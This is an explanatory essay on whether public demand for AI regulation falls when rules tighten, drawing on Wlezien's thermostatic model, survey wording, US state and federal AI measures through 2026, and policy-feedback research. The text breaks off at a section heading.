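# Will public opinion on AI regulation swing back as policy moves?

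## How AI has been regulated and how surveys measure demand for rules

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, executive orders and the powers of agencies that predate it. Most rules that single out AI are only a few years old. Some require companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier models, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Others ban certain uses or make companies liable for harm their products cause. In the United States, the federal government has mostly loosened its rules since January 2025, while several states have tightened theirs. Most Americans now tell pollsters they want more regulation.

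When people say they want more AI regulation, they are describing a gap between the rules they want and the rules they think they have. The gap can close if governments add rules or if people lose interest in having them, perhaps because AI has come to seem less alarming. It can also stay open through years of legislation if people's demands grow as fast as the body of law. Political scientists disagree about how demand would change if governments added rules or removed them. Some think demand eases once policy moves, others that a law in force builds up its own supporters or enemies, and others that accidents and party leaders matter more than anything in the law.

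### Relative and absolute preference

The terms used here come from research on government budgets. In *The Public as Thermostat*, Wlezien (1995) treated the American public's demand for more spending as the difference between the level of policy the public wants (P*) and the level it has (P). Most polls measure this difference.

A relative preference is whether people want more, less or the same regulation compared with the rules they think exist now, as in "AI needs more regulation." An absolute preference is support for a given rule or level of regulation, whatever the present rules are, as in "companies should have to test their models before release." Someone in Sacramento who has never heard of California's AI law is comparing the regulation they want with an out-of-date baseline, so the law cannot have changed their answer to a relative question.

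Nobody observes the wanted level directly. Wlezien thought it "would border on the absurd" to assume that ordinary people have a specific figure in mind for the defence budget. His P* represents the middle of what people want, with some wanting more and others less. To track it over time, he needed proxies. For defence, he used the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it, reasoning that people want more defence when a rival is more threatening.

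He also needed a single number for relative preference. He chose net support, the percentage of people who want more minus the percentage who want less, and researchers still use it. In the spending surveys he used, between 25% and 50% of respondents said the government was spending about the right amount, depending on the programme and the year. The median voter was often in that group, so tracking the median voter's answer would have shown no change for years at a time. Net support can change even when the median answer stays the same.

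An invented example shows how much the two kinds of preference can diverge. In a country with no AI law, 70% of adults favour a law requiring companies to submit large models to independent safety tests. On regulation in general, 60% want more, 30% are content and 10% want less, so net support for more regulation is +50. Parliament then passes the testing law. A year later, 70% still favour it, but only 35% want more regulation, while 45% are content and 20% want less, so net support for more regulation has fallen to +15.

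That is a drop of 35 points, and it could happen without one person changing their mind about safety tests. The rules moved up toward the wanted level, so a newspaper would be wrong to report a collapse in support for AI regulation. If the same drop happened with no new law, the wanted level must have fallen (unless people mistakenly thought the government had acted), and support for the testing law would probably have fallen with it. A pollster who asks only the relative question can't tell these cases apart.

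American opinion on welfare is a real case of the same problem, with the signs reversed. Soroka (2017), in *The Importance and Variability of Public Responsiveness to Policy*, plotted net support for welfare spending over roughly four decades and found no lasting rise. When he used a statistical model to remove the effect of existing spending on people's answers, the estimated absolute preference for spending had risen, mostly in step with the economy. That estimate depends on the model being sound. Still, net support can stay flat even when the public wants much more spending than it used to.

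Soroka explains that pollsters ask the relative question because people may well have absolute preferences but in most areas of policy cannot easily put them into words. This seems at least as true of AI as of welfare. Nearly anyone can say they want more AI regulation than there is now, but few could say how much they want on any scale.

### Three things "swing back" can mean

People who predict a backlash against AI rules may mean quite different things. The mildest is a sustained fall in net support for more regulation, which is the plain sense of "swing back". This happens in the invented country above, although even after the fall more people there want additional rules than want fewer.

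A majority wanting less regulation than it has would be a much stronger outcome. Net support would have to fall well below zero, and the group content with current rules would have to shrink. In the invented country, 20% want less, so this has not happened.

A fall in net support for regulation is not evidence that a majority wants repeal, because repeal concerns an absolute preference about a particular law. People can complain of too much regulation in general and still defend nearly every rule when a pollster names it. They can also want one clumsy statute replaced with something tougher. A forecast of falling net support should therefore not be used to support a forecast of majority support for repeal, or the reverse.

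### What governments have done since 2023

Testing whether opinion follows policy requires a record of which way policy moved. The table shows the direction of each move and how far it got. "Mixed" means that a measure would add rules in one place and remove them in another.

| Date | Move | Direction | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Tighter | In effect until January 2025 |
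| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Tighter | Law; duties arrive in stages |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden order | Looser | In effect |
| Mid-2025 | First attempt in Congress to block state AI laws | Looser | Failed |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Tighter | In force since January 2026 |
| November 2025 | European Commission proposes delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules | Looser | A proposal at that date |
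| Late 2025 | Second attempt in Congress to block state AI laws | Looser | Failed |
| December 2025 | Trump order against state AI laws | Looser | In effect; asks for a federal law |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Tighter | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| June 2026 | Trump order on early government access to new models | Tighter | In effect; voluntary |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Tighter | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
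| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | Mixed | Pending in September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Senate draft with a power to block models | Mixed | Draft |

The Biden order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Trump administration revoked it on its first day in office, according to Mondaq's account of a later order. Republican leaders then sought preemption, a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. They tried twice to attach it to bills that Congress had to pass and failed both times, according to Toscano and Stone (2026) in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*. Quinlan (2025) reported the second attempt in November 2025 in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting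 Some State AI Regulations*, writes that Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 telling White House officials to recommend federal legislation overriding state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, so "looser" in the table describes its aim more than its effect.

States continued to regulate AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits do not start until 2028, according to *Illinois Raises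 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In June 2026 the White House partly changed course because, according to Mondaq, models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own had altered its view of the risks. A new order tightened oversight through a voluntary system in which companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* calls it the first order to give Washington a role in assessing the security capabilities of advanced AI in advance. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order gives no authority to create licences or permits for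 models.

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on how companies develop AI. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills by September, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. The most developed began in June as the draft Great American AI Act, by Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). The draft would have placed federal duties on frontier developers. It would also have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After seven weeks of comment, the sponsors introduced a successor with narrower preemption, the FRONTIER Act. It would require published safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports to a new Commerce Department under secretary,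 according to Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only plausible action before the November elections was a weak measure on the electricity costs of AI. The Democrats have since won control of the Congress that sits from January 2027. They plan many bills on AI systems and data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) and the Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set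 Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). A larger federal tightening is therefore possible in 2027, though the president could still veto any bill.

The European Union already has a general AI statute, the AI Act. Its bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and leaves regulators to apply their existing powers.

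### Why AI policy has no budget line

Wlezien chose government budgets because a budget states a commitment in money, is set every year, and goes either up or down. Even then, he had to use judgement to decide whether housing assistance counted as spending on "welfare" or on "big cities". Measuring AI rules depends almost entirely on judgement, because a duty to publish a safety plan, a fine, an audit and a ban have no common unit. For example, the Senate draft would let the federal government stop a model's release but would also override California's SB 53. To call that a net tightening or a net loosening, someone has to decide how many state reporting duties the federal power to block a release is worth, and there is no agreed way to compare them.

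Inflation poses a similar problem. Wlezien measured appropriations in constant 1982 dollars, because a fixed budget shrinks in real terms as prices rise. AI regulation has no such correction. A reporting rule written for the models of 2025 may cover less of what worries people once models can do much more, and voters could reasonably feel that regulation had weakened even though legislators had not changed it. An analyst could also describe the same shift as a rise in the wanted level of regulation, and the polls would not settle which description is right.

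The public could respond to a rule when lawmakers announce it, when they enact it, or when an agency enforces it, sometimes years later. Wlezien faced a similar question about spending, since the public might react to news of appropriations or to the money once it was paid out. For defence, the reaction came early. He noted that most of the public response visible in surveys each March already showed in a poll from the previous December. If opinion on AI rules works the same way, the signing of SB 315 in July 2026 should affect it more than the first audits in 2028.

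Public opinion may not respond to AI policy the way it responds to defence spending, which gets a great deal of press. Soroka and his colleagues gathered about 600,000 articles touching on defence that two American newspapers published between 1980 and 2015, and nearly two-fifths mentioned spending. Soroka argues that the public can respond only where it gets enough clear and accurate information about policy, and that dividing authority between national and regional governments makes that information less clear. This division is acute in American AI policy, where California and the federal government moved in opposite directions in the same year.

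A failed attempt to block state laws changes no rule, but weeks of coverage could persuade people that protections are about to vanish and increase demand for more. The voluntary order of June 2026 could reduce demand by giving the impression of government control, even though it places no new obligation on any company. People might notice enforcement less than any other stage of policy, unless it ends in a large fine or takes away a product they use. Anyone testing whether opinion follows policy has to choose which stage's date to treat as the policy change, and that choice can determine the result.

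### How pollsters put the question

Surveys on AI ask about regulation in several ways, and newspapers tend to report all of them as "support for regulation".

| Question, in outline | What the respondent weighs up | Kind of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI be more regulated, less regulated, or about the same as now? | Wanted rules against present rules | Relative |
| Has the government done too little or too much to regulate AI? | Wanted rules against the government's record | Relative |
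| Is the government doing enough? | The same, with no way to answer "too much" | Relative, one-sided |
| Do you worry that the government will go too far, or not far enough? | Wanted rules against expected rules | Relative to a forecast |
| Do you support a law that would do X? | The rule itself | Absolute |

The two questions at the top of the table are the closest to what Wlezien used, and both yield a figure for net support. Answers to the "too little or too much" form also reflect views of the government's conduct, since a respondent may think the law is adequate but officials are doing too little. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a British survey in this form from September 2023, in which 60% answered "too little" and 3% "too much", giving net support of +57.

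Asking whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI is less useful than a question that also offers "too much" as an answer. People who think the government has overreached have to say it is doing enough, as do people who are content, so the share who want fewer rules can't be subtracted from the share who want more. The question can show a fall in demand for more rules, but not whether a majority wants fewer.

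The question about going too far requires respondents to predict what their government will do. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly report on AI, reports that in 2025, 41% of Americans said federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and more than a third were unsure. Net support is +14, but even apart from the difference in country, this measures something different from the British +57, because the answers depend on what people expect of their government as well as what they want. An announcement alone could change the answers, and so could an election. Net support also counts both the unsure and the contented as zero, so if the unsure made up their minds in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure would rise without anyone changing sides.

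Absolute questions name a specific measure. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has warned publicly against preemption, and found that about 80% favoured Congress making AI companies legally liable for harms to children. Passing such a law would not by itself give anyone a reason to answer differently, but supporting the measure would then mean wanting to keep it, and people who liked the proposal may see the law differently once they know its drawbacks.

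Some wordings fall between the two kinds. Dreksler and colleagues mention a British survey that asked whether the government should create *new* regulations or laws to prevent job losses from AI. Although the question resembles one about a named policy, the word "new" ties the answer to current law, and a person satisfied with a jobs law passed last year ought to say no. Another survey in their review asked whether people disagreed that "AI regulation is not needed". Supporters of today's rules and campaigners for far stricter ones would both disagree, so the result could stay steady however much legislation passed.

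These differences would matter less if one organisation had asked the same question about AI for decades, as the American General Social Survey has done on spending since 1973. Dreksler and colleagues built a database of some 1,800 survey questions about AI from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. As of April 2025 they knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, and they warned that small changes in terminology can produce vastly different responses. An apparent trend across polls from different firms may therefore reflect changes in wording rather than opinion.

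## The view that demand falls when rules tighten and rises when they loosen

Going into 1980, Americans wanted much more defence spending. Ronald Reagan won the presidency that year and raised the defence budget steeply, and demand for further increases fell over the next several years. Stuart Soroka gave this example in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), a podcast interview with him and Christopher Wlezien. He also cited the early 2000s, when a large share of Americans thought taxes were too high. After George W. Bush cut taxes, fewer people thought so, and the drop was largest among the richer citizens who had gained most from the cuts.

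Soroka and Wlezien regard this as normal for a public that knows roughly what its government is doing. They compare it to a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off once it is warm enough. People ask for more policy when they have less than they want, ask less strongly as the government supplies it, and start asking for less if the government goes too far. On this view, new AI rules should lower net support for more regulation, and repeal should raise it.

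### The thermostatic equation

Wlezien wrote the idea as a subtraction:

R = P* − P

R is the relative preference, P* the wanted level and P the policy now in place. Subtracting last year's values from this year's gives the version that matters for forecasting, where Δ means "change in":

ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

Demand (R) changes when either the level of regulation the public wants or the level it has changes. Suppose regulation came in units. If the public wanted 60 and had 40, R would be 20. If the government then added 10 units, R would fall to 10. But if an accident in the same year raised the wanted level to 75, R would rise to 25, even though the rules had tightened and people were reacting to them as the theory says.

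Real data do not come in such units. Net support is in percentage points and defence policy is in dollars, while the wanted level has no unit because nobody observes it. Researchers therefore estimate a looser equation. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, write it in this form:

R = a + b₁U + b₂P + e

U is a proxy for the wanted level, such as fear of a foreign rival. Here a is the intercept, e is the unexplained remainder, and the coefficients b₁ and b₂ convert the proxy and the policy into points of net support. If the proxy, the policy and net support were all measured on the same scale, b₁ would be 1 and b₂ would be −1. They aren't, so the theory predicts only that b₁ should be positive and b₂ negative. A reliably negative b₂ is called the thermostatic response.

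This makes the theory easier to satisfy than the subtraction alone suggests, because b₂ can be any negative number. It also means that an estimate from one field cannot be applied to another. A forecaster cannot use findings about defence budgets to work out how many points of net support California's SB 53 should have removed.

The theory also holds that politicians respond to the public by supplying more of what it asks for. Spending and opinion therefore affect each other, but Wlezien points out that this works against his finding. Politicians who spend more when demand is high create a positive link between spending and demand, so the negative coefficient he found appears despite that link.

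### What Wlezien found in American budgets

The General Social Survey asks Americans whether the country is spending "too much, too little, or about the right amount" on a list of programmes. Wlezien used the answers on defence and on five social programmes: big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. For years the survey skipped, he used results from other pollsters who asked the same question. Comparable figures for appropriations, the sums Congress votes to each purpose, began only in 1976, so he could study year-to-year changes from 1977 to 1991. That gave him 15 observations for defence and 75 for the five social programmes combined.

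For defence, he used net dislike of the Soviet Union as a proxy for the level people wanted. For social programmes, he used a consumer survey that asked whether people expected good times or widespread unemployment over the next five years, because earlier research had found that Americans become more liberal when they are optimistic about the economy. The table shows his estimates of how net support changes when appropriations rise by 1% after inflation.

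| Appropriations that rise by 1% | Change in net support (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | −2.70 | 0.41 |
| A social programme's own budget, all five pooled | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Welfare's own budget | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| All social programmes taken together | −0.18 | 0.04 |

As a rule of thumb, an estimate is reliable if it is at least twice its standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved it. The defence estimate is well over twice its standard error. Appropriations and attitudes to the Soviet Union together accounted for 84% of the variation in yearly changes in net support for defence spending.

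With only fifteen observations, two or three unusual years could produce such a result. When Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases, the coefficient shrank only to −2.46. He also dropped the Soviet proxy, and appropriations and net support still moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.56. Chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about three times in a hundred. He also found that a big increase lowered demand more than a small one.

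An earlier study by Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett had found no such reaction to defence spending. Wlezien replied that they had averaged polls across each calendar year, which blurs the reaction because the public responds to a defence budget soon after Congress passes it. His reply is persuasive for defence, but it also shows how easily an analyst can miss the effect, or find one, by choosing different dates.

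The evidence for social spending is much weaker. Welfare was the only one of the five social programmes where people responded reliably to the programme's own budget. People did respond to the total, wanting less for each programme when Congress voted more for the five combined, but the effect of a 1% rise was a fifteenth of the effect for defence. Wlezien attributed this to a lack of information about individual programmes. In 1982, for example, someone might easily have learned that Reagan was cutting "social programs" without learning which ones. Better-educated people also responded more strongly to social spending, whereas the response to defence spending was much the same at every level of education. He found no reliable response to spending on crime, foreign aid or space exploration.

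Soroka and Wlezien later tested the information explanation directly, as they told the Niskanen Center. They collected coverage since 1980 from 17 newspapers and six television stations and counted the sentences that reported spending going up or down. In defence, welfare and health, the coverage followed actual budgets and opinion followed the coverage. They found no such effects in education and the environment. Opinion often responded to several years of coverage added together, though they had expected it to respond to the latest change in policy. If the public learns about AI rules in this way, it might take years to register a law that few people noticed when it passed.

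### How fast policy must grow before demand falls

The intercept, 11.53, is the part of the defence result that matters most for AI. Wlezien worked with yearly changes, so the intercept means that net support for more defence spending would rise by 11.53 points in a year when Congress froze defence appropriations after inflation and Americans' feelings about the Soviet Union stayed the same. He interprets this as a steady rise in the amount of defence people want.

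Appropriations have to grow fast enough to cancel the upward drift of 11.53 points a year, or demand will rise. Each 1% of growth lowers demand by 2.70 points, so the break-even rate is 11.53 ÷ 2.70, or about 4.3% a year. For social spending, the intercept is 1.96 and the coefficient is 0.18, so the break-even rate is about 10.9%. The next table applies both equations to different rates of growth, assuming no change in the Soviet threat or in economic expectations.

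| Real growth in appropriations | Change in net support, defence | Change in net support, social programmes |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | +25.0 | +2.9 |
| 0% | +11.5 | +2.0 |
| 5% | −2.0 | +1.1 |
| 10% | −15.5 | +0.2 |
| 15% | −29.0 | −0.7 |

A government could raise social spending by 5% a year after inflation, which is fast, and demand for more could still rise every year. Each 1% of growth would lower demand, but not by enough to offset demand's upward drift. An observer who compared only the two trends would wrongly conclude that the public was ignoring policy, or even that higher spending was making people want more.

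The same arithmetic suggests that one burst of policy has a temporary effect. If defence appropriations grew by 10% in one year and then stopped growing, net support would drop by 15.5 points, then rise by 11.5 points a year, passing its starting point in the second year of the freeze. To keep demand down, policy has to keep rising faster than the level the public wants.

These rates are rough because each is the ratio of two uncertain estimates. Wlezien gives 8.1% for social spending, from a version of the equation that also accounts for how the amount of defence spending people want affects their demand for social programmes. When the Soviet threat grew, people wanted less social spending, but a better economic outlook did not make them want less defence. In 2022 he told the Niskanen Center that spending has to grow by only 2–3% a year after inflation to keep demand steady.

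The drift may also have causes other than rising demand for policy. Van Hauwaert and colleagues note that the spending questions impose no budget constraint, so people can ask for more of everything without giving anything up. Questions about AI regulation are similar, because few respondents will be thinking about the cost of compliance. An intercept also absorbs any steady influence the analyst left out.

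Given the break-even calculation, the thermostatic view implies that net support for AI regulation will fall after a new law only if the rules tighten faster than the wanted level of regulation rises. That level could be rising quickly as AI systems become more capable every few months. A rise in demand after deregulation is therefore weak evidence for the theory, since a rising wanted level might have produced it even without the deregulation. A fall in demand after tightening would be much better evidence, provided that nothing else had reduced the wanted level.

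### Britain and Canada

Wlezien's first results came from one country. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, a working paper that later became a book of the same title, repeated the test in the United States, Britain and Canada, where pollsters had asked nearly the same question for years. They expected the response to be strongest in Britain, weaker in the United States and weakest in Canada, because federalism makes it harder for people to see what government is doing. In Britain, the national government made most decisions.

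| Country | Yearly observations per area | Reliable fall in demand as spending rises | Weak or no reliable fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 18 | Defence, health, education | Roads (weak) |
| United States | 26 | Defence, welfare, health, education, environment, cities | None |
| Canada | 14 to 18 | Welfare, environment | Defence (weak), health, education, transport |

By this count the United States does at least as well as Britain, but the British responses were larger. An extra £1 billion for defence, about 4% of the budget, lowered net support by 15 points. An extra $10 billion in the United States, about 3.3%, lowered it by 2.1 points. The figures are not fully comparable because the American equation includes the previous year's opinion, so its figure covers only the immediate effect. Soroka and Wlezien still judge the British response greater after allowing for the size of the budgets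 and how much they vary.

They also separated spending changes shared across social programmes from those specific to each one. The British responded to spending on health and education specifically. Americans clearly did so only for welfare, and on education and the environment they responded to the overall trend in social spending. Canadians also mostly responded to the overall trend, except on welfare. If opinion on AI works like American opinion on education, people may respond to whether government seems to be becoming more or less active overall, and hardly at all to a particular AI statute.

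The ranking of the three countries fits this account of federalism but can't establish it, because the countries differ in many other ways. Opinion can still respond to policy under federalism. *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States* (2013) found such a response within individual states on education and welfare spending, though its abstract notes "important qualifications".

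The Canadian results are statistically fragile. Some of the equations estimate five quantities from 14 yearly observations. In the first version of the defence equation, the coefficient on spending was positive, the opposite of what the theory predicts, though not reliably different from zero. When Soroka and Wlezien removed a time trend, the coefficient turned negative and weakly significant. They removed the trend because it was closely correlated with the other variables and, without any reaction to spending, would imply that demand grows forever. Still, the defence result is not strong evidence, because its sign depends on whether the trend is included.

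Gaps in the surveys add to the problem. Gallup asked the British question in only 13 separate years, and the authors filled missing years in all three countries by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring ones. They acknowledge that this mostly makes the estimates look more reliable. The best argument for the theory is that the predicted negative sign appears in all three countries and in nearly every spending area, which would be surprising if it were due to chance. The size of the response is much less consistent. For each 1% of spending, the American defence response in this study is less than a quarter of Wlezien's original figure, partly because the authors used money spent instead of money voted, for which they lacked comparable British and Canadian figures.

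### The choice of proxy

Every test needs a proxy for the level of policy the public wants, and the proxy has changed from study to study. For social spending, Wlezien began with economic expectations. In the three-country study, he and Soroka used the "misery index", the sum of unemployment and inflation, after failing to find a separate proxy for each programme. When the index rose, the British wanted more spending on education and Canadians wanted less on health and the environment, while Americans showed no reliable reaction. Researchers who can choose among proxies that behave so differently have considerable freedom to find the result they expect.

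Van Hauwaert and colleagues used a longer run of data, on American education, environment, health and welfare spending from 1976 to 2019. They wanted to explain "policy mood", the political scientist James Stimson's name for the tendency of opinions on different issues to move together in a liberal or conservative direction. They found that mood moves both because the levels of spending people want rise and fall together and because people react to policy. As the economy grew, people wanted more spent on social programmes. As total social spending grew, net support for more spending fell by about 2.4 points for every extra $100 billion. This response shrank only slightly when they controlled for the president's party, which voters may use as a shortcut to guess where policy is heading. Economic output, spending and the president's party together accounted for about half of the movement in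 opinion.

A footnote in the same paper reports that the coefficient on spending turns positive when economic output is left out of the equation, as if spending more made people want still more. This happens because output and social spending rose almost in lockstep over those four decades, with a correlation of 0.95. Rising output increased demand for spending while rising spending reduced it, and the two effects roughly cancel out in the raw figures.

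The paper presents this as support for the theory, since R is by definition the difference between P* and P, and we shouldn't expect to see the effect of one while ignoring the other. That is a fair reply, but a critic can fairly answer that if the result appears only with the right proxy, it depends heavily on the choice of proxy. This criticism applies less to the original defence finding, because that finding held without a proxy.

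For AI the difficulty is worse, because nobody has tested a proxy for how much AI regulation people want. Fear of AI and the pace of AI progress are obvious candidates. Without a tested proxy, a supporter of the theory could explain away any result. If demand for more regulation rose after a new law, they could say that the amount people want must have grown faster than the amount they got. The theory can be refuted only if the analyst names the proxy before looking at the polls.

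### Rules in place of budgets

Nearly all of this evidence concerns government spending. Jennings (2009), in *The Public Thermostat, Political Responsiveness and Error-Correction*, applied the model to border control and asylum in Britain and explained why studies of policy other than spending are rare. Pollsters seldom ask year after year whether people want more or less of a policy, except on spending. Legislation is also hard to measure, because a law either passes or does not, while the things it is meant to influence change by degrees.

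Soroka and Wlezien (2009) reply in their later book chapter, *Public Preferences and Spending*, that almost everything governments do requires money, and that for regulation money is a means to an end. Their argument is reasonable for a regulator with thousands of inspectors, whose budget partly reflects how strictly it enforces the rules. It is much less convincing for AI. California's SB 53 mainly places duties on developers, so the state could double those duties without much changing its own budget. In his Niskanen Center interview, Wlezien argued more modestly that the model could in theory cover policies other than spending if researchers could measure changes in the level of policy people want. Soroka acknowledged that their data were entirely about budgets.

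Of the few tests researchers have attempted, the closest to a study of rules is about European integration. Franklin and Wlezien (1997), in *The Responsive Public*, compared European opinion surveys from 1971 to 1994 with policy data from the Official Journal, where the European Community published its laws. They found that opinion on unification responded to policy, but only as the issue became more salient. If the same holds for AI, rules that governments adopt while most voters are paying attention to other issues would leave demand unchanged.

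Immigration fits the theory less well, even though it has been prominent in European politics for decades and the response ought to be strong. In *Immigration as a thermostat?*, Van Hauwaert (2023) used more than 500 series of survey questions to build yearly measures of opinion for 13 West European countries between 1980 and 2017. He had no good yearly measure of policy, so he used the number of asylum seekers arriving per 1,000 inhabitants to indicate how permissive each country was. More arrivals went with more restrictive opinion, as the theory predicts, but the link was very small and never statistically significant. Ten extra asylum seekers per 1,000 people would shift opinion by about 1%, and the average country took in 1.2. Governments did respond to opinion, and asylum numbers fell after the public became more hostile to immigration.

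Two problems weaken this result as evidence against the theory, though the result doesn't support the theory either. Asylum numbers depend on wars abroad as well as on rules at home, and the opinion measure mixed questions about policy with questions about immigrants themselves, such as whether people would accept a foreigner marrying into the family. Jennings, Farrall and colleagues (2017), in *Penal Populism and the Public Thermostat*, report a clearer response on crime in Britain, but there the public was reacting to crime rates rather than to rules.

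The closest equivalent to the spending question for regulation is Gallup's long-running question to Americans about whether the government regulates business too much, too little or about the right amount. In the mid-2000s, according to Arora's *Government Regulation*, 40% said about the right amount, a third said too much and roughly a quarter said too little. The share answering "too much" began to climb in 2009, although the financial crisis of 2008 might have been expected to increase demand for regulation, and it reached a record 50% in 2011. Gallup suggested that people might be reacting to the Obama administration and to new rules such as the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation.

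This looks like a thermostatic response to rules, and it is probably the best precedent for a backlash against AI regulation. But the timing is not a perfect fit, because the climb was under way in 2009 and Dodd-Frank did not become law until July 2010. People may have been responding to the debate, or to the arrival of a Democratic president. The rise was also uneven across parties. The share of Republicans answering "too much" went from 40% in 2006 to 84% in 2011, which Gallup called a major factor in the overall increase. In the spending data, by contrast, Soroka and Wlezien found that supporters of both parties respond to policy in almost the same way.

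The growth in "too much" answers came mostly from people who would once have said "about right". The share answering "too little" hardly changed between 2003 and 2012, so the swing did not come from people who had wanted more regulation becoming satisfied, as the thermostat metaphor suggests. Net support for AI regulation could likewise fall because people who had been content turn against the rules, even if as many people as ever want more.

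The shift also lasted. In September 2014, 49% of Americans said there was too much government regulation of business and 22% said there was too little, for net support of −27, according to Gallup's *Few Americans Want More Gov't Regulation of Business*. Three years later, with Donald Trump in office and promising deregulation, the figures were 45% and 23%, according to Bowman's (2017) *Where Is The Public On Government Regulation?*. Net support had risen to −22, a small move in the direction the theory predicts, though eight months is a short time for a new president to loosen many rules.

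Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, find the thermostatic pattern on issues that divide the parties, where voters can tell from a change of government which way policy is about to move. On nonpartisan issues they expect no reaction to a change of government, because voters expect much the same policy from either party. On a third group of issues, opinion follows long shifts in social values and keeps moving one way for decades, whoever is in power. AI does not yet clearly belong to any of these groups. A Republican and a Democrat jointly sponsored the most developed federal bill of 2026, while a Republican president was trying to override state AI laws and Democrats were preparing new ones for 2027.

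## The view that rules change their own support once in force

The thermostatic model describes how people react when policy moves towards or away from the level they want, but it mostly leaves open where that level comes from. Wlezien looked for causes outside the policy, such as dislike of the Soviet Union or hopes for the economy. Other political scientists think policy is itself one of the causes, an effect they call policy feedback. People who live under a rule for several years may get used to it, benefit from it or resent the burdens it puts on them, and so come to want more or less regulation than before.

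Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, argued that feedback works in two main ways. Policies give people resources and incentives, and they also supply information and cues that shape how people interpret the world. A state pension is a resource that gives everyone who draws it a reason to vote for politicians who protect it. A ban on smoking in restaurants pays nobody, but it may lead diners to conclude that smoke is dangerous and that smoking beside a stranger is rude.

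### How a rule gains or loses supporters

For a benefit to win support, people have to receive it, notice it and trace it to the government. They then have a reason to defend the policy, and once enough of them organise, politicians find it dangerous to attack. *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* (Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu, 2022) describes this process in the case of Social Security, America's state pension. Republican politicians and conservative elites resisted it at first, but its beneficiaries grew strong enough to make lawmakers of both parties protect it. When the Reagan administration threatened benefits in the 1980s, political participation among older Americans jumped.

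Large benefits do not always create enough support to keep a policy in place. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American policymakers introduced emergency rental assistance, expanded the child tax credit and paused student loan payments. According to Roosevelt Forward's *What We've Learned about Policy Feedback* (2023), many supporters expected such obvious benefits to lead to extensions or similar policies. Mostly they did not, and the measures expired. People may have had too little time to organise around temporary help.

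Rules that give people no money can still change what they think is normal. American states banned smoking in restaurants at different times, and *Attitudinal Policy Feedback and Public Opinion* (Pacheco 2013) compares attitudes before and after the bans. Once a ban was in place, people disliked smokers more and thought secondhand smoke more harmful. Those who had lived under a ban for a long time were also more supportive of further restrictions in public places. This is the opposite of a thermostatic response, in which support for further rules falls as rules tighten.

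A rule can also win people over by turning out less bad than they feared. Before it takes effect, opponents can predict almost any harm, and nobody can check whether they are right. Afterwards, most people find that their lives continue much as before.

Policies can also undermine their own support by causing losses nobody anticipated, according to an argument by the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver that Larsen (2019) cites in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*. The risk is greatest when the losers are already organised, as an industry with a trade association would be. Ambitious politicians can erode support further by pointing to the losses from a rival's policy, which is an easy case to make because voters tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. A policy can also lose support without getting any worse, if people learn of alternatives they had not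 considered when it passed.

The theory therefore allows support to rise, fall or stay the same once a rule is in force. It can fit any poll unless the analyst says beforehand which kinds of rule should gain support and which should lose it. The thermostatic model has the same problem when it lacks a tested proxy for the level of regulation the public wants.

### Why support for a rule can grow while demand for more falls

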